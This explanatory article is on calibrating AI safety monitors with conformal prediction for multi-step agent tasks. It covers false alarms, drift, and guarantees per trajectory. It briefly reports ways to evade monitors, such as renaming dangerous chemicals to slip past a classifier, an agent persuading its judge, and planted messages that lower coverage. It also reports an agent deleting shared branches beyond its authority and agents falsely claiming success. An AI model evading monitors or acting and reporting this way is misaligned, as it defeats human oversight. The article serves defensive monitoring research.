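# Safety monitors for multi-step language model tasks when the data are not exchangeable

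## What a safety monitor does and how its threshold is set

A safety monitor scores what a language model receives, computes or produces, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Companies use monitors to catch requests for help with weapons or hacking and, increasingly, harmful actions by models that operate software on a user's behalf. Conformal prediction, a standard statistical method for choosing the threshold, uses a set of labelled examples to find one with a guaranteed error rate. The guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, and the successive actions within one task are not.

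A language model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and run in a loop. The model issues a tool call, software executes it and returns the result, and the model issues the next call. A step is a point in this loop at which the monitor produces a score, such as a tool call, a stage of reasoning or a turn of conversation. The trajectory is the ordered record of one task, from the request to the last step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from the company's coding agent. A user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code base). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A monitor should have stopped the deletion but not the listing, which was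 harmless.

### Kinds of monitor

Some monitors use the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). An activation probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and averages over the tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They convert the probe's output into a score between 0 and 1 and act when it exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Probes add almost no computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. The linear probe in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) has 5,377 parameters, and it outperformed language models with billions of parameters at spotting harmful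 prompts. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes on live servers, notes that the signal is available while the model is still processing its input, so a probe, unlike a classifier of the model's output, can raise an alarm before any problematic text appears.

Text classifiers are separate models trained on labelled text, ranging from word statistics to fairly large language models. Llama Guard, a widely used classifier, estimates the probability that a conversation is safe. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Anthropic's Claude Haiku to assess each reply alongside its prompt. They had found that attackers could evade a classifier that saw only replies by having the model use other names for dangerous chemicals, for instance calling them food flavourings.

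A language model can also serve as a judge. Its operator writes instructions in plain language, adds the material to be assessed and parses the model's answer. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a Claude model checks each potentially risky action before it runs. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose from the judge's input so that the agent cannot persuade the judge to approve an action. OpenAI, however, argues in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that a monitor with access to a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than one limited to actions and outputs. The two approaches can complement each other, since judging actions can catch an agent that conceals its reasoning, and monitoring reasoning can catch bad intent behind actions that look harmless.

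Language model judges take a lot of compute, so developers often screen cases first with a monitor that takes less. Kramár and colleagues use a probe as the first monitor. They accept the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and call a language model only for the scores in between. The combination sent about 8% of cases to the language model and made fewer errors than either component alone, though the error bars are wide.

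### Measuring a monitor's errors

The false-alarm rate is the share of safe units that the monitor flags. The detection rate, called power in statistics and recall in machine learning, is the share of unsafe units that it flags. Some papers instead report the complement of the detection rate, as *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) does with its miss rate, the share of unsafe cases that the monitor fails to flag.

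A monitor's false-alarm rate depends on whether it is counted per step or per trajectory. In Anthropic's tests, the full auto mode pipeline blocked 0.4% of harmless tool calls, which is a false-alarm rate per step. It also detected 83% of real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, though the sample had only 52 of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included at least one blocked action. Some of those blocks were presumably correct, and Gusto's work differs from Anthropic's, so the 10% does not measure false alarms per trajectory. But a reader who knew only the 0.4% would not expect blocks in so many sessions.

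A detection rate can be worthless without a false-alarm rate beside it. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and showed a language model judge only the customer's request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged, so the judge had exactly the same input for those runs as for the clean ones. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the clean runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults at all.

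The share of a monitor's alarms that are correct also depends on how rare unsafe trajectories are. A judge tested in *StepShield* (2026) had a detection rate of 95.4% and a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. In a test set where 8.1% of the trajectories were unsafe, about 60% of its alarms were correct. If one trajectory in a thousand were unsafe, which seems closer to ordinary use, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct at the same two rates. Designers therefore usually fix a low false-alarm rate first and then measure the detection rate that remains.

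Researchers often summarise a monitor by its AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe example scores higher than a random safe one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) used simple classifiers based on word frequencies to find trajectories in which an agent claimed success after failing, and reports AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.95 on two benchmarks. AUROC is convenient because it does not require a threshold, but this also means it does not show how a monitor will perform at any particular threshold. Suppose 5% of safe examples score above every unsafe example and the other 95% score below all of them. The AUROC is 0.95, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% the monitor catches no unsafe examples. Another monitor with the same AUROC could rank 95% of unsafe examples above every safe one and the other 5% below, and so catch 95% of unsafe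 examples with no false alarms.

### Exchangeability

Data are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely. Cards turned over one at a time from a shuffled deck have this property, so the tenth card is as likely to be an ace as the first. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) formally defines random variables $Z_1, \ldots, Z_n$ as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering.

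Exchangeability is weaker than independence. The cards in a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because if the first card is an ace, the chance that the second is an ace falls from 4 in 52 to 3 in 51. Dependence can also make a repeated result more likely. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) gives an example with two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it twice. Heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads each have probability 0.09, so the tosses are exchangeable. But a head on the first toss raises the chance of a head on the second from 50% to 82%, because it makes it more likely that the coin is the one that favors heads.

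Exchangeable data can depend strongly on one another, but their distribution cannot change with position. A deck in factory order holds the same 52 cards as a shuffled one, but it is not exchangeable, because anyone who knows the order can tell which part of the deck a card came from.

### The threshold from 99 safe examples

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop conformal prediction in the late 1990s, originally to give each prediction a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. An alarm needs only a simple variant, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) presents as a method for detecting outliers. This variant belongs to split conformal prediction, the most common form of the technique, which splits the data into one set for training and another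 for setting the threshold.

Suppose a developer has a finished monitor that gives higher scores to more suspicious examples, and wants it to flag at most 5% of safe ones. The developer collects 99 safe examples that played no part in training. This is the calibration set. The monitor scores all 99, and the developer sorts the scores from smallest to largest. With $n$ calibration examples and a target rate $\alpha$, the rule is to set the threshold at the score with rank

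$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here $k = 100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score, and the monitor raises an alarm on any new example that scores higher.

This works because of where a new safe example can fall when its score is ranked with the 99 calibration scores, from lowest to highest. If the 100 examples are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, just as a given card is equally likely to be anywhere in a shuffled deck. Its score exceeds the threshold only if it is higher than at least 95 of the calibration scores, which means a rank from 96 to 100. These are five of the 100 possible ranks, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%. Ties can only lower this probability, since a score equal to the threshold sets off no alarm.

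The argument holds for any distribution of scores and any sample size. But if the calibration set has fewer than 19 safe examples and the target is 5%, the rank that the rule requires does not exist, and the only safe choice is never to raise an alarm. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999 safe examples.

### What the guarantee covers

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new example. A developer has only one calibration set, and an unlucky one gives a threshold that is too low. Angelopoulos and Bates show that with 99 independent calibration examples and no ties, the share of safe examples that fall below the threshold follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution. About nine in ten such calibration sets therefore produce a true false-alarm rate between 2% and 9%. With 999 examples, the standard deviation of that rate falls from about 2.2 percentage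 points to 0.7.

The standard guarantee is also marginal, as Paoletti (2025) stresses in *Conformal prediction for reliable AI*. It holds on average across the whole population, not for each case. A monitor could therefore meet its 5% target while never flagging short requests and flagging a large fraction of long ones.

The guarantee holds for any score, even an uninformative one. If a monitor produced random numbers, the procedure would still deliver a 5% false-alarm rate, but the monitor would catch only 5% of unsafe examples. The proof doesn't involve unsafe examples, so it gives no assurance about detection. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, measured how much the score matters when monitoring a model's solutions to mathematics problems. At a false-alarm target of around 30%, scores from a model trained to check reasoning steps caught over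 90% of the wrong solutions, while the solving model's own confidence in its words, calibrated in the same way, caught about half.

A developer who cares more about missed attacks can calibrate the monitor on malicious conversations instead of innocent ones. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) takes this approach. It guarantees the share of attacks that the monitor stops in time, but gives no guarantee about how many innocent users the monitor cuts off.

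### Conformal risk control

A false alarm either happens or does not, but some costs come in degrees, such as the fraction of a task's safe steps that a monitor interrupts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to losses of this kind. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on calibration example $i$ when the threshold is $\lambda$, and let $B$ be the largest loss possible. The rule picks the lowest threshold that satisfies an inequality:

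$$\hat\lambda = \inf\left\{\lambda : \frac{L_1(\lambda) + \cdots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\}.$$

If the examples are exchangeable, the expected loss on a new one is then at most $\alpha$. The $B$ in the numerator is the largest possible loss, used in place of the new example's unknown loss. If each false alarm counts as a loss of 1, this rule reduces to the earlier one. With 99 examples and a 5% target, the number of calibration scores above the threshold plus one may not exceed five. At most four scores may therefore lie above the threshold, which is again the 95th smallest score.

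The formula requires a loss that never increases as the threshold rises, such as the fraction of safe steps interrupted. The fraction of a trajectory's alarms that are false can increase, because a higher threshold can remove the correct alarms first. For losses like this, the guarantee can provably fail almost completely.

Both methods also require the new example to be exchangeable with the old ones. A difference between the data a monitor was built on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift, and the new data are then out-of-distribution. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Distribution shift can also affect thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds for some of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and there is no particular reason to expect a company's own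 traffic to be exchangeable with it. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, but its design was different, so comparing the two figures does not show how well a threshold set on WildChat would work on production traffic.

The 5% may not hold for agents, for two reasons. The proof assumes one score per example, but an agent's task may produce twenty, each with its own chance of setting off the alarm. The tasks also change from month to month as users find new work for the agent and developers give it new tools.

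## Why the steps of one task are not exchangeable

The steps of an agent task are not exchangeable. Each step depends on earlier ones, scores drift as a task goes on, only some tasks last long enough to have late steps, and the monitor's interventions change what the agent does next. A developer who has recorded 99 safe tasks of 20 steps each therefore has 1,980 scored steps, but not 1,980 exchangeable calibration examples. If the developer applies the conformal rule to them anyway, the threshold falls at about the 95th percentile, but false alarms are not guaranteed to stay at 5% of safe steps. A separate problem, which would remain even if the steps were exchangeable, is that the monitor has 20 chances to raise a false alarm in each task.

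### Each step depends on earlier ones

Suppose a coding agent opens the wrong configuration file at step 3, edits it at step 4, and tests the edit at step 5. If the monitor scores something in the file as suspicious, all three steps get high scores.

In *ConformalNL2LTL*, Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a system that translates instructions for robots into logical formulas, one symbol at a time. Every prompt contains the formula built so far, so each prompt depends on the one before. The researchers concluded that they could not apply conformal prediction separately at each step, so they applied it to the whole sequence of prompts.

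The 1,980 steps are not exchangeable because they come in clusters. Steps of one task resemble each other more than they resemble steps of other tasks, and shuffling all the steps together would destroy that pattern. Dependence alone would not rule out exchangeability, as the two biased coins showed.

Some of the resemblance between steps comes from the task itself. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examines monitors that predict whether an agent will fail. In its opening example, an agent solved one coding task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate, without looking at the run, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs but exactly 0.5 within each task. On a full benchmark, this kind of predictor reached 0.945. Monitors that did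 read the runs reached only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task in its early stages. Safety monitors may do better than failure predictors, but any score that mostly reflects the task will be nearly the same at every step.

Similar scores within a task reduce the information in a calibration set. In the extreme case, all 20 steps of a task have the same score, and the 1,980 steps provide only as much information as 99 independent examples. The true false-alarm rate then varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. The developer would have expected 0.5 percentage points after treating all 1,980 steps as independent.

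A model's earlier replies also affect its later ones. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) split 48 mathematics problems into pieces and gave models one piece per turn. In one condition the model saw its own earlier replies, and in the other it saw only the user's messages. GPT-4o-mini solved 69% of the problems with its replies in view and 90% without them, and Mistral-7B solved 6% with them and 35% without. Llama-4 Scout also solved fewer problems with its replies in view, but the difference was not statistically significant. Mistral replied in the early turns that it needed more information, and it tended to do so again at the last turn, when it had everything it needed. The two conditions also differed in context length, so the content of the replies may not explain the whole effect.

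### Scores drift with position and context length

An agent's context at step 20 holds far more text than at step 2, most of it tool output and the agent's own earlier work. Both the agent and the monitor can behave differently as a result.

Şenol also built dialogues of 100 turns in which a model had to track something such as a budget or warehouse stock. Each turn had an exact answer, and the questions did not get harder, but accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns. When the model received a correct summary of the current state at each turn, accuracy stayed more than 0.5 higher. While accuracy fell without the summaries, the model's reasoning remained almost as coherent as at the start, and its repeated attempts at the same question became more alike. A monitor that treats unstable answers as suspicious would therefore have given its lowest suspicion scores late in the dialogue,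 when most answers were wrong.

Monitors can also get worse as the record they read grows. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors that were near-perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones.

A small made-up example shows what drift does to a threshold. Suppose that the score of a safe step $t$ is

$$S_t = U_t + 0.02\,t, \qquad t = 1, \ldots, 20,$$

where each $U_t$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Nothing about the agent's safety changes during the task, but the score rises by 0.02 per step, perhaps because the monitor finds long contexts slightly suspicious. The developer pools the steps from many such tasks and looks for the threshold that 5% of them exceed.

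That threshold is 1.21. Scores in the first 10 steps never exceed 1.20, so those steps produce no false alarms. From step 11 on, step $t$ exceeds the threshold if $U_t > 1.21 - 0.02t$, which has probability $0.02t - 0.21$. The false alarm rate is therefore 1% at step 11, 3% at step 12, and so on up to 19% at step 20. These ten rates add up to 100%, so the average over all 20 steps is 5%.

So the pooled rate is exactly on target, yet step 13 is the only one at which the rate is actually 5%. The first half of the task is also where the monitor is least sensitive to real danger, since an unsafe step there has to score much further above the typical safe step to cross the threshold. If the $U_t$ are independent, the monitor flags about 66% of safe tasks at least once:

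$$1 - (0.99 \times 0.97 \times 0.95 \times \cdots \times 0.81) \approx 0.66.$$

Suppose users start giving the agent tasks of 30 steps, and the developer does not change the threshold. The false-alarm rate at step 30 is 39%, and the average over all steps rises from 5% to 13%. If the $U_t$ are independent, 99% of safe tasks set off at least one alarm.

The scores in this example can be independent and still not be exchangeable, because each score's distribution depends on its position. A developer could remove this drift by subtracting $0.02t$ from each score. Real drift is harder to remove because its shape is unknown and may vary with the agent, the tools and the kind of task.

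### Only some tasks reach the late steps

Late steps come disproportionately from hard tasks, because only long tasks have a thirtieth step and long tasks tend to be hard. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 coding agents on 500 software problems. Every agent took more steps on harder problems, and every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112% depending on the agent.

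A long run mostly indicates a hard problem rather than a bad run, so the late steps that a monitor checks come disproportionately from hard problems. In a comparison of different agents on the same problem, the successful ones took more steps on average, 44.0 against 39.6.

Selection of this kind can distort error rates even if no score drifts. Suppose there are 100 safe tasks, of which 80 are easy and take 10 steps each, while 20 are hard and take 40 steps each. Each group contributes 800 steps. Say the monitor wrongly flags 1% of steps in easy tasks and 9% in hard ones, perhaps because hard tasks involve more unusual commands, and that the rate is the same at every step within a task. The pooled rate is 5%, but from step 11 on, only hard tasks remain, and the rate is 9%. If alarms are independent within each task, the monitor wrongly flags at least one step in about 10% of the easy tasks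 and 98% of the hard ones, a difference that can't be seen from the pooled rate.

A score that states a probability is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 30% of cases with a score of 0.3 turn out to be positive. *Lost in the Funnel* (2026) shows that a calibrated score stays calibrated among the cases that survive a selection if and only if, among cases with the same score, survival is uncorrelated with the outcome. Selection by the score itself meets this condition. Survival to step 30 may not, because it depends on things the score may not capture, such as whether the agent's tests keep failing.

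An alarm threshold's false-alarm rate can change from step to step even if the score remains perfectly calibrated as a probability. The rate depends on the whole distribution of safe scores, which can shift whenever survival to later steps is related to the score.

### Interventions change the later steps

Recordings made before a monitor goes live show what an agent does when nothing interrupts it. If the live monitor blocks a command to delete a directory, for example, the agent reads the refusal and might then ask the user or delete the files one by one. The old recordings contain neither of these steps.

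In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured how much interventions can change the rest of a task. They trained a small language model to predict from a partial run whether an agent would fail, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on unseen tasks. They then let it intervene up to three times per task, either by undoing the agent's last action or by adding a warning to its context. On a set of questions that require several searches, the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% to below 39% under every version of the intervention. The success rate of another, GLM-4.7, fell by between zero and four percentage points.

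They explain these results with three numbers: the share $p$ of tasks that the agent fails without intervention, the share $r$ of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and the share $d$ of successes that it turns into failures. Intervention changes the success rate by

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only if $p > d/(r+d)$. In a simulated household where the agent Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of tasks, a pilot put $r$ at about 12% and $d$ at about 56%. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, and intervention did help there, by a few points. An agent that usually succeeds has much more to lose.

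These experiments show that the steps after an alarm can differ greatly from the steps that would have followed without it. They measured success rather than false alarms, so they do not show how far off a threshold would be after an intervention. The first alarm in a task does not have this problem because the monitor has not yet changed anything, unless the agent knows about the monitor and behaves differently from the start.

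If a monitor stops every task it flags, it also affects the data for its next calibration, because its logs contain no late steps from safe tasks that scored high early on. A developer who recalibrates on those logs will have too few high-scoring late steps and will probably set the threshold too low for late steps.

### Repeated chances of a false alarm

Suppose now that none of these problems exists, and that every safe step has the same false-alarm probability $p$. A task with $n$ steps still gives the monitor $n$ chances to be wrong. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, sets out the consequence. If alarms at different steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a safe task is

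$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If a monitor has a 5% false alarm rate per step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a safe session is 22.6% after 5 steps, 40.1% after 10 and 64.2% after 20. Anthropic measured a rate of 0.4% per tool call for the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode. At that rate, about one safe session in three would contain a false alarm after 100 independent calls.

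Without independence, the formula no longer holds, and the task's false-alarm rate can be anywhere from $p$ to the smaller of 1 and $np$. It cannot be lower than $p$ because an alarm at any one step flags the task, and it cannot exceed $np$ because that is the sum of the rates at all steps. It equals $p$ when the same tasks set off the alarm at every step, and $np$ when no task sets it off more than once. With 20 steps at 5% each, the range is 5% to 100%. More data on single steps cannot narrow this range, because the task's rate depends on how alarms cluster within tasks.

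Compounding is a different problem from non-exchangeability. The monitor in this case meets its 5% guarantee at every step, but a user whose work is stopped cares about the error rate for the whole task. Comparing the earlier example with and without drift in the scores shows how the two problems interact. Both versions have a pooled rate of 5% over 20 steps, and the longer tasks use the same threshold.

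| Safe tasks flagged at least once | 20 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No drift, independent steps | 64% | 79% |
| Drift, independent steps | 66% | 99% |
| No drift, same $U$ throughout the task | 5% | 5% |
| Drift, same $U$ throughout the task | 19% | 39% |

Over 20 independent steps, drift hardly matters because compounding already accounts for most of the increase in the rate. Drift matters much more if each task has a single $U$ that stays the same throughout. In that case there is no compounding, and drift alone raises the rate from 5% to 19%. Real tasks presumably fall between these extremes.

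In practice, it can be hard to tell compounding from drift. *TRACE* (2026) tested two detectors that score a reply as the model writes it. On one dataset, most of their false alarms came from the longest fifth of the safe replies. Compounding alone could produce this pattern, but so could drift or a difference in subject matter between long and short replies.

### Calibrated steps do not make a calibrated trajectory

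Even if a monitor's probability estimate for each step is calibrated, a developer cannot in general multiply the estimates to get the probability that the whole task goes well. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, proves this with a simple counterexample.

Suppose a task has two steps and succeeds only if both succeed, and one toss of a fair coin decides both steps. If both succeed on heads and fail on tails, each step succeeds half the time, so a monitor that always estimates a 50% chance of success is perfectly calibrated at each step. Multiplying the two estimates gives 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time. If instead the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the same estimates are still perfectly calibrated at each step, but the task never succeeds. So no formula that uses only the single-step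 estimates can give the right probability of task success in both cases.

What is missing is the correlation between the steps. Count the outcome of step $k$ as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If it succeeds with probability $p_k$, its standard deviation is $\sigma_k = \sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$. For two steps whose outcomes have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both succeed is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

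Lin and colleagues extend this to $T$ steps. Let $p_k$ be the overall probability that step $k$ succeeds, and $q_k$ the probability that it succeeds when all earlier steps have succeeded. Let $R_k$ be the probability that the first $k$ steps all succeed. The true success rate of the task is the product of the $q_k$, whereas the developer has multiplied the $p_k$. Changing the first product into the second one factor at a time shifts the result by at most $|q_k - p_k|$ at each change, because all the other factors are at most 1. At the first step, $q_1$ and $p_1$ are the same, so

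$$\left|R_T - \prod_{k=1}^{T} p_k\right| \le \sum_{k=2}^{T} |q_k - p_k|.$$

Let $\rho_k$ be the correlation between success at step $k$ and success at all the steps before it. The covariance of these two events is $R_{k-1}(q_k - p_k)$, and dividing it by their standard deviations gives $\rho_k$. Solving for the gap yields

$$q_k - p_k = \rho_k\,\sigma_k\sqrt{\frac{1}{R_{k-1}} - 1}.$$

In the first coin example, $\rho_2 = 1$ and the other quantities are all one half, so the bound is 0.5, while the actual error is 0.25. The bound soon becomes useless for long tasks because its last factor grows as unbroken runs of success become rare. In a typical case with 20 steps, correlations of about 0.13 are enough to push the bound above 1, and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The bound also covers only the average success rates $p_k$. An agent's stated confidence varies around these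 averages from run to run, which adds further error.

The proof assumes that one failed step makes the whole task fail. This is often false for agents, since they can retry a failed command. But it is true by definition for alarms, because no later step can undo a monitor's flag. If "success" means that a safe step sets off no alarm, the product of the $p_k$ is the same calculation that turned 5% into 64.2%. When the steps are positively correlated, more tasks finish without an alarm than the product implies, so 64.2% is too high.

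Some evidence on the size of these correlations comes from Lin and colleagues, who studied agents' errors rather than alarms. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, they found positive correlations for both models they tested. Beyond the first few steps, the product of the per-step success rates underestimated how often the agent had made no mistake. In chains of questions without a real environment, they found a correlation in only one of four conditions, and it was small. This fits the idea that dependence is stronger when later steps use the results of earlier ones.

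### Loss of coverage when the context changes

A threshold is therefore likely to fail when the text around a question changes, but we can't tell from this by how much. Hu and Su (2026) measured the effect in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, keeping the questions the same. They used the original form of conformal prediction, with sets of answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. Each set includes every answer the model gives a probability above a calibrated cutoff.

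In one experiment, the cutoff was calibrated on four open models, each answering multiple-choice questions alone. The questions were then asked again with a made-up conversation containing six messages from other "agents". When the messages all gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. About 20% of right answers dropped out of their sets and 3% entered, which accounts for the loss. When the messages all gave the right answer, or disagreed with each other, coverage rose slightly. Wrong messages reduced coverage less at stricter targets, by 8.6 points at 95% and not at all at 99%, where the sets are so large that they exclude very little.

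Coverage fell much further on some questions than it did on average. Hu and Su also combined the four models into a single predictor and looked at the tenth of questions on which its confidence, without any messages, was just above the cutoff. Coverage for these questions fell from 87% to 47%. An attacker could find questions like these without knowing the right answers. By targeting the 10% of questions on which the predictor's reported confidence was lowest, an attacker could cut coverage there from 92% to 52%. Coverage over all questions would fall only from 90% to 86%, which an operator watching the overall figure might well not notice.

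Hu and Su call this a score-mechanism shift, because the distribution of questions is unchanged but the model scores their answers differently. A standard repair for distribution shift gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new data. It has no effect here, because every question is as common as before and so all the weights equal 1. Counting the messages as part of the input would require a known distribution of messages to compute the weights, and an attacker can choose the messages at will. Separate cutoffs for each model did not solve the problem either. Gemma-2-9B kept its 90%, but the other three models ended up between 61% and 74%.

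Calibrating on questions that included the misleading messages restored 90% coverage by enlarging the answer sets from an average of 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. A system that acts alone only when the set contains a single answer, and otherwise asks a human, could then handle only 3.6% of questions alone, compared with 44.6% under the original calibration without messages.

These were single questions rather than tasks with tools, and the messages were invented to mislead. Ordinary tool output would probably do less harm. But an agent reads new text at almost every step, including search results, error messages and replies from other agents. A cutoff calibrated on first steps, before any of that text arrives, is much like one calibrated on models answering alone.

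## Guarantees for whole trajectories

The usual fix is to calibrate on tasks instead of steps. For each of the 99 safe tasks, the developer keeps only the highest score that any step received. The same rule as before then sets the threshold at the 95th smallest of these 99 scores. The live monitor compares each step's score with this threshold as the step arrives. A safe task sets off an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so the 5% limit now applies to the share of safe trajectories with at least one false alarm.

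### Why dependence within a task is harmless

Let $Z_i$ be the $i$-th trajectory, $s_t(Z_i)$ its score at step $t$, and

$$M_i = \max_t s_t(Z_i)$$

its highest score. The proof has four steps.

1. The developer fixed the scoring function before looking at the calibration set, and the monitor applies it to every trajectory in the same way. $M_i$ therefore depends on trajectory $i$ alone.
2. If the 99 calibration trajectories and the new one are exchangeable, their 100 highest scores are exchangeable too, because shuffling the trajectories shuffles the scores in the same way.
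3. The earlier ranking argument then applies, so the new trajectory's highest score exceeds the 95th smallest calibration score with probability at most 5%.
4. The highest score exceeds the threshold if and only if the score of at least one step does.

The proof makes no assumption about what happens inside a trajectory, because reordering whole trajectories leaves the order of steps within each one unchanged. Steps may resemble each other, scores may drift, and tasks may differ in length. The agent's reaction to an alarm doesn't matter, since the guarantee concerns only whether a safe task triggers a first alarm. The score at step $t$ may depend on everything up to that step, so the proof also covers monitors that accumulate evidence across steps.

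In the earlier example with drifting scores and independent steps, the pooled threshold of 1.21 flagged 66% of safe tasks. With a large calibration set, calibrating on each task's highest score raises the threshold to about 1.365, and the monitor flags 5% of them. If each task instead has a single $U$ throughout, the threshold approaches 1.35. The developer doesn't need to know which case applies.

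However, detection can get worse. All the false alarms in the independent case now come from steps 19 and 20, and an unsafe first step has to score about 0.35 above the highest score a safe first step can reach to raise an alarm. A developer who wants the monitor to be sensitive early on still has to remove the drift from the score.

An older method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% evenly among the 20 steps and calibrates each at 0.25%. This also works under any dependence between steps, because a task's false-alarm rate can't exceed the sum of the rates at its steps. But if the same tasks score high at every step, the task's rate falls to 0.25%, far below the rate the developer would accept, and the monitor misses attacks. The correction also requires a known maximum number of steps, and at 0.25% the conformal rule needs at least 399 safe examples of each step, while calibrating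 on highest scores needs 19 safe tasks.

The guarantee is still marginal, and long tasks tend to get more than their share of the false alarms because they have more chances to produce a high score.

The trajectories must still be exchangeable, because the second step of the proof fails otherwise. Suppose users start giving the agent tasks of 30 steps. The threshold of 1.365 then flags 81% of safe tasks if the steps are independent, and the threshold of 1.35 flags 25% if each task has a single $U$. Tasks may also not be exchangeable if similar ones are clustered, as when the 99 calibration tasks come from ten users and the next task comes from an eleventh. This is the same problem that the steps had earlier.

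### Robots that ask for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed this method for language models that plan a robot's actions. Someone might tell a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. The model lists four possible actions, the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and the model gives each option a probability. Conformal prediction keeps the options above a calibrated cutoff. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

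Ren and colleagues could not calibrate each step of a multi-step task separately, so they labelled the right action at every step of each calibration task and kept one number per task, the lowest probability that the model gave to a right action. If the score is one minus the probability, this is again the highest score. At each step, the robot can then form a set of the actions whose probability clears a single cutoff, without seeing the rest of the task. Every set in a task contains the right action if and only if the task's lowest probability clears the cutoff.

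The proof also accounts for human intervention. In the calibration tasks, each step follows only correct actions. The same is true of the live robot as long as its sets contain the correct action, because either the robot takes that action or a person picks it. Conformal prediction bounds the probability that any set leaves out the correct action. The argument assumes that the person always answers correctly.

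Ren and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences. With a target of 75%, the robot's plans were right in 76% of 50 trials, compared with 41% when it never asked for help. But it asked for help at least once in 92% of the trials, so the guarantee required a lot of human attention.

Sundarsingh and colleagues apply the same principle to their translator, which writes a logical formula one symbol at a time. They set a target for the share of whole instructions translated correctly, and they assume independence between instructions, not between symbols. To save human effort, the translator consults a second language model when the first is unsure, and it asks the user only if more than one option appears in both models' sets. This cut the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%.

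### Average and high-confidence guarantees

With 99 independent safe trajectories, the false-alarm rate averages 5% over calibration sets, but about 44% of the sets give a threshold whose true rate is above 5%. A developer who will calibrate only once may prefer a stronger guarantee, such as 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5%. Ren and colleagues use this kind of guarantee with 400 calibration tasks, making the cutoff strict enough that the target holds for 99% of calibration sets.

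The smallest number of safe trajectories that can support such a statement follows from a short calculation. The most cautious threshold that $n$ trajectories can provide is the largest of their highest scores. Let $c$ be the level that exactly a share $\alpha$ of all safe trajectories exceed. The threshold is too low only if it falls below $c$, which means that all $n$ trajectories stayed below $c$. Each does so with probability $1-\alpha$. If they are independent, all of them do so with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. The developer wants this to be at most $\delta$, the accepted chance of an unlucky calibration set:

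$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

For a 5% rate at 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the developer needs 59 safe trajectories. For a 10% rate, it is 28.4, so 29 are enough.

| Target false-alarm rate per trajectory | Minimum for the average guarantee | Minimum for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
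| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

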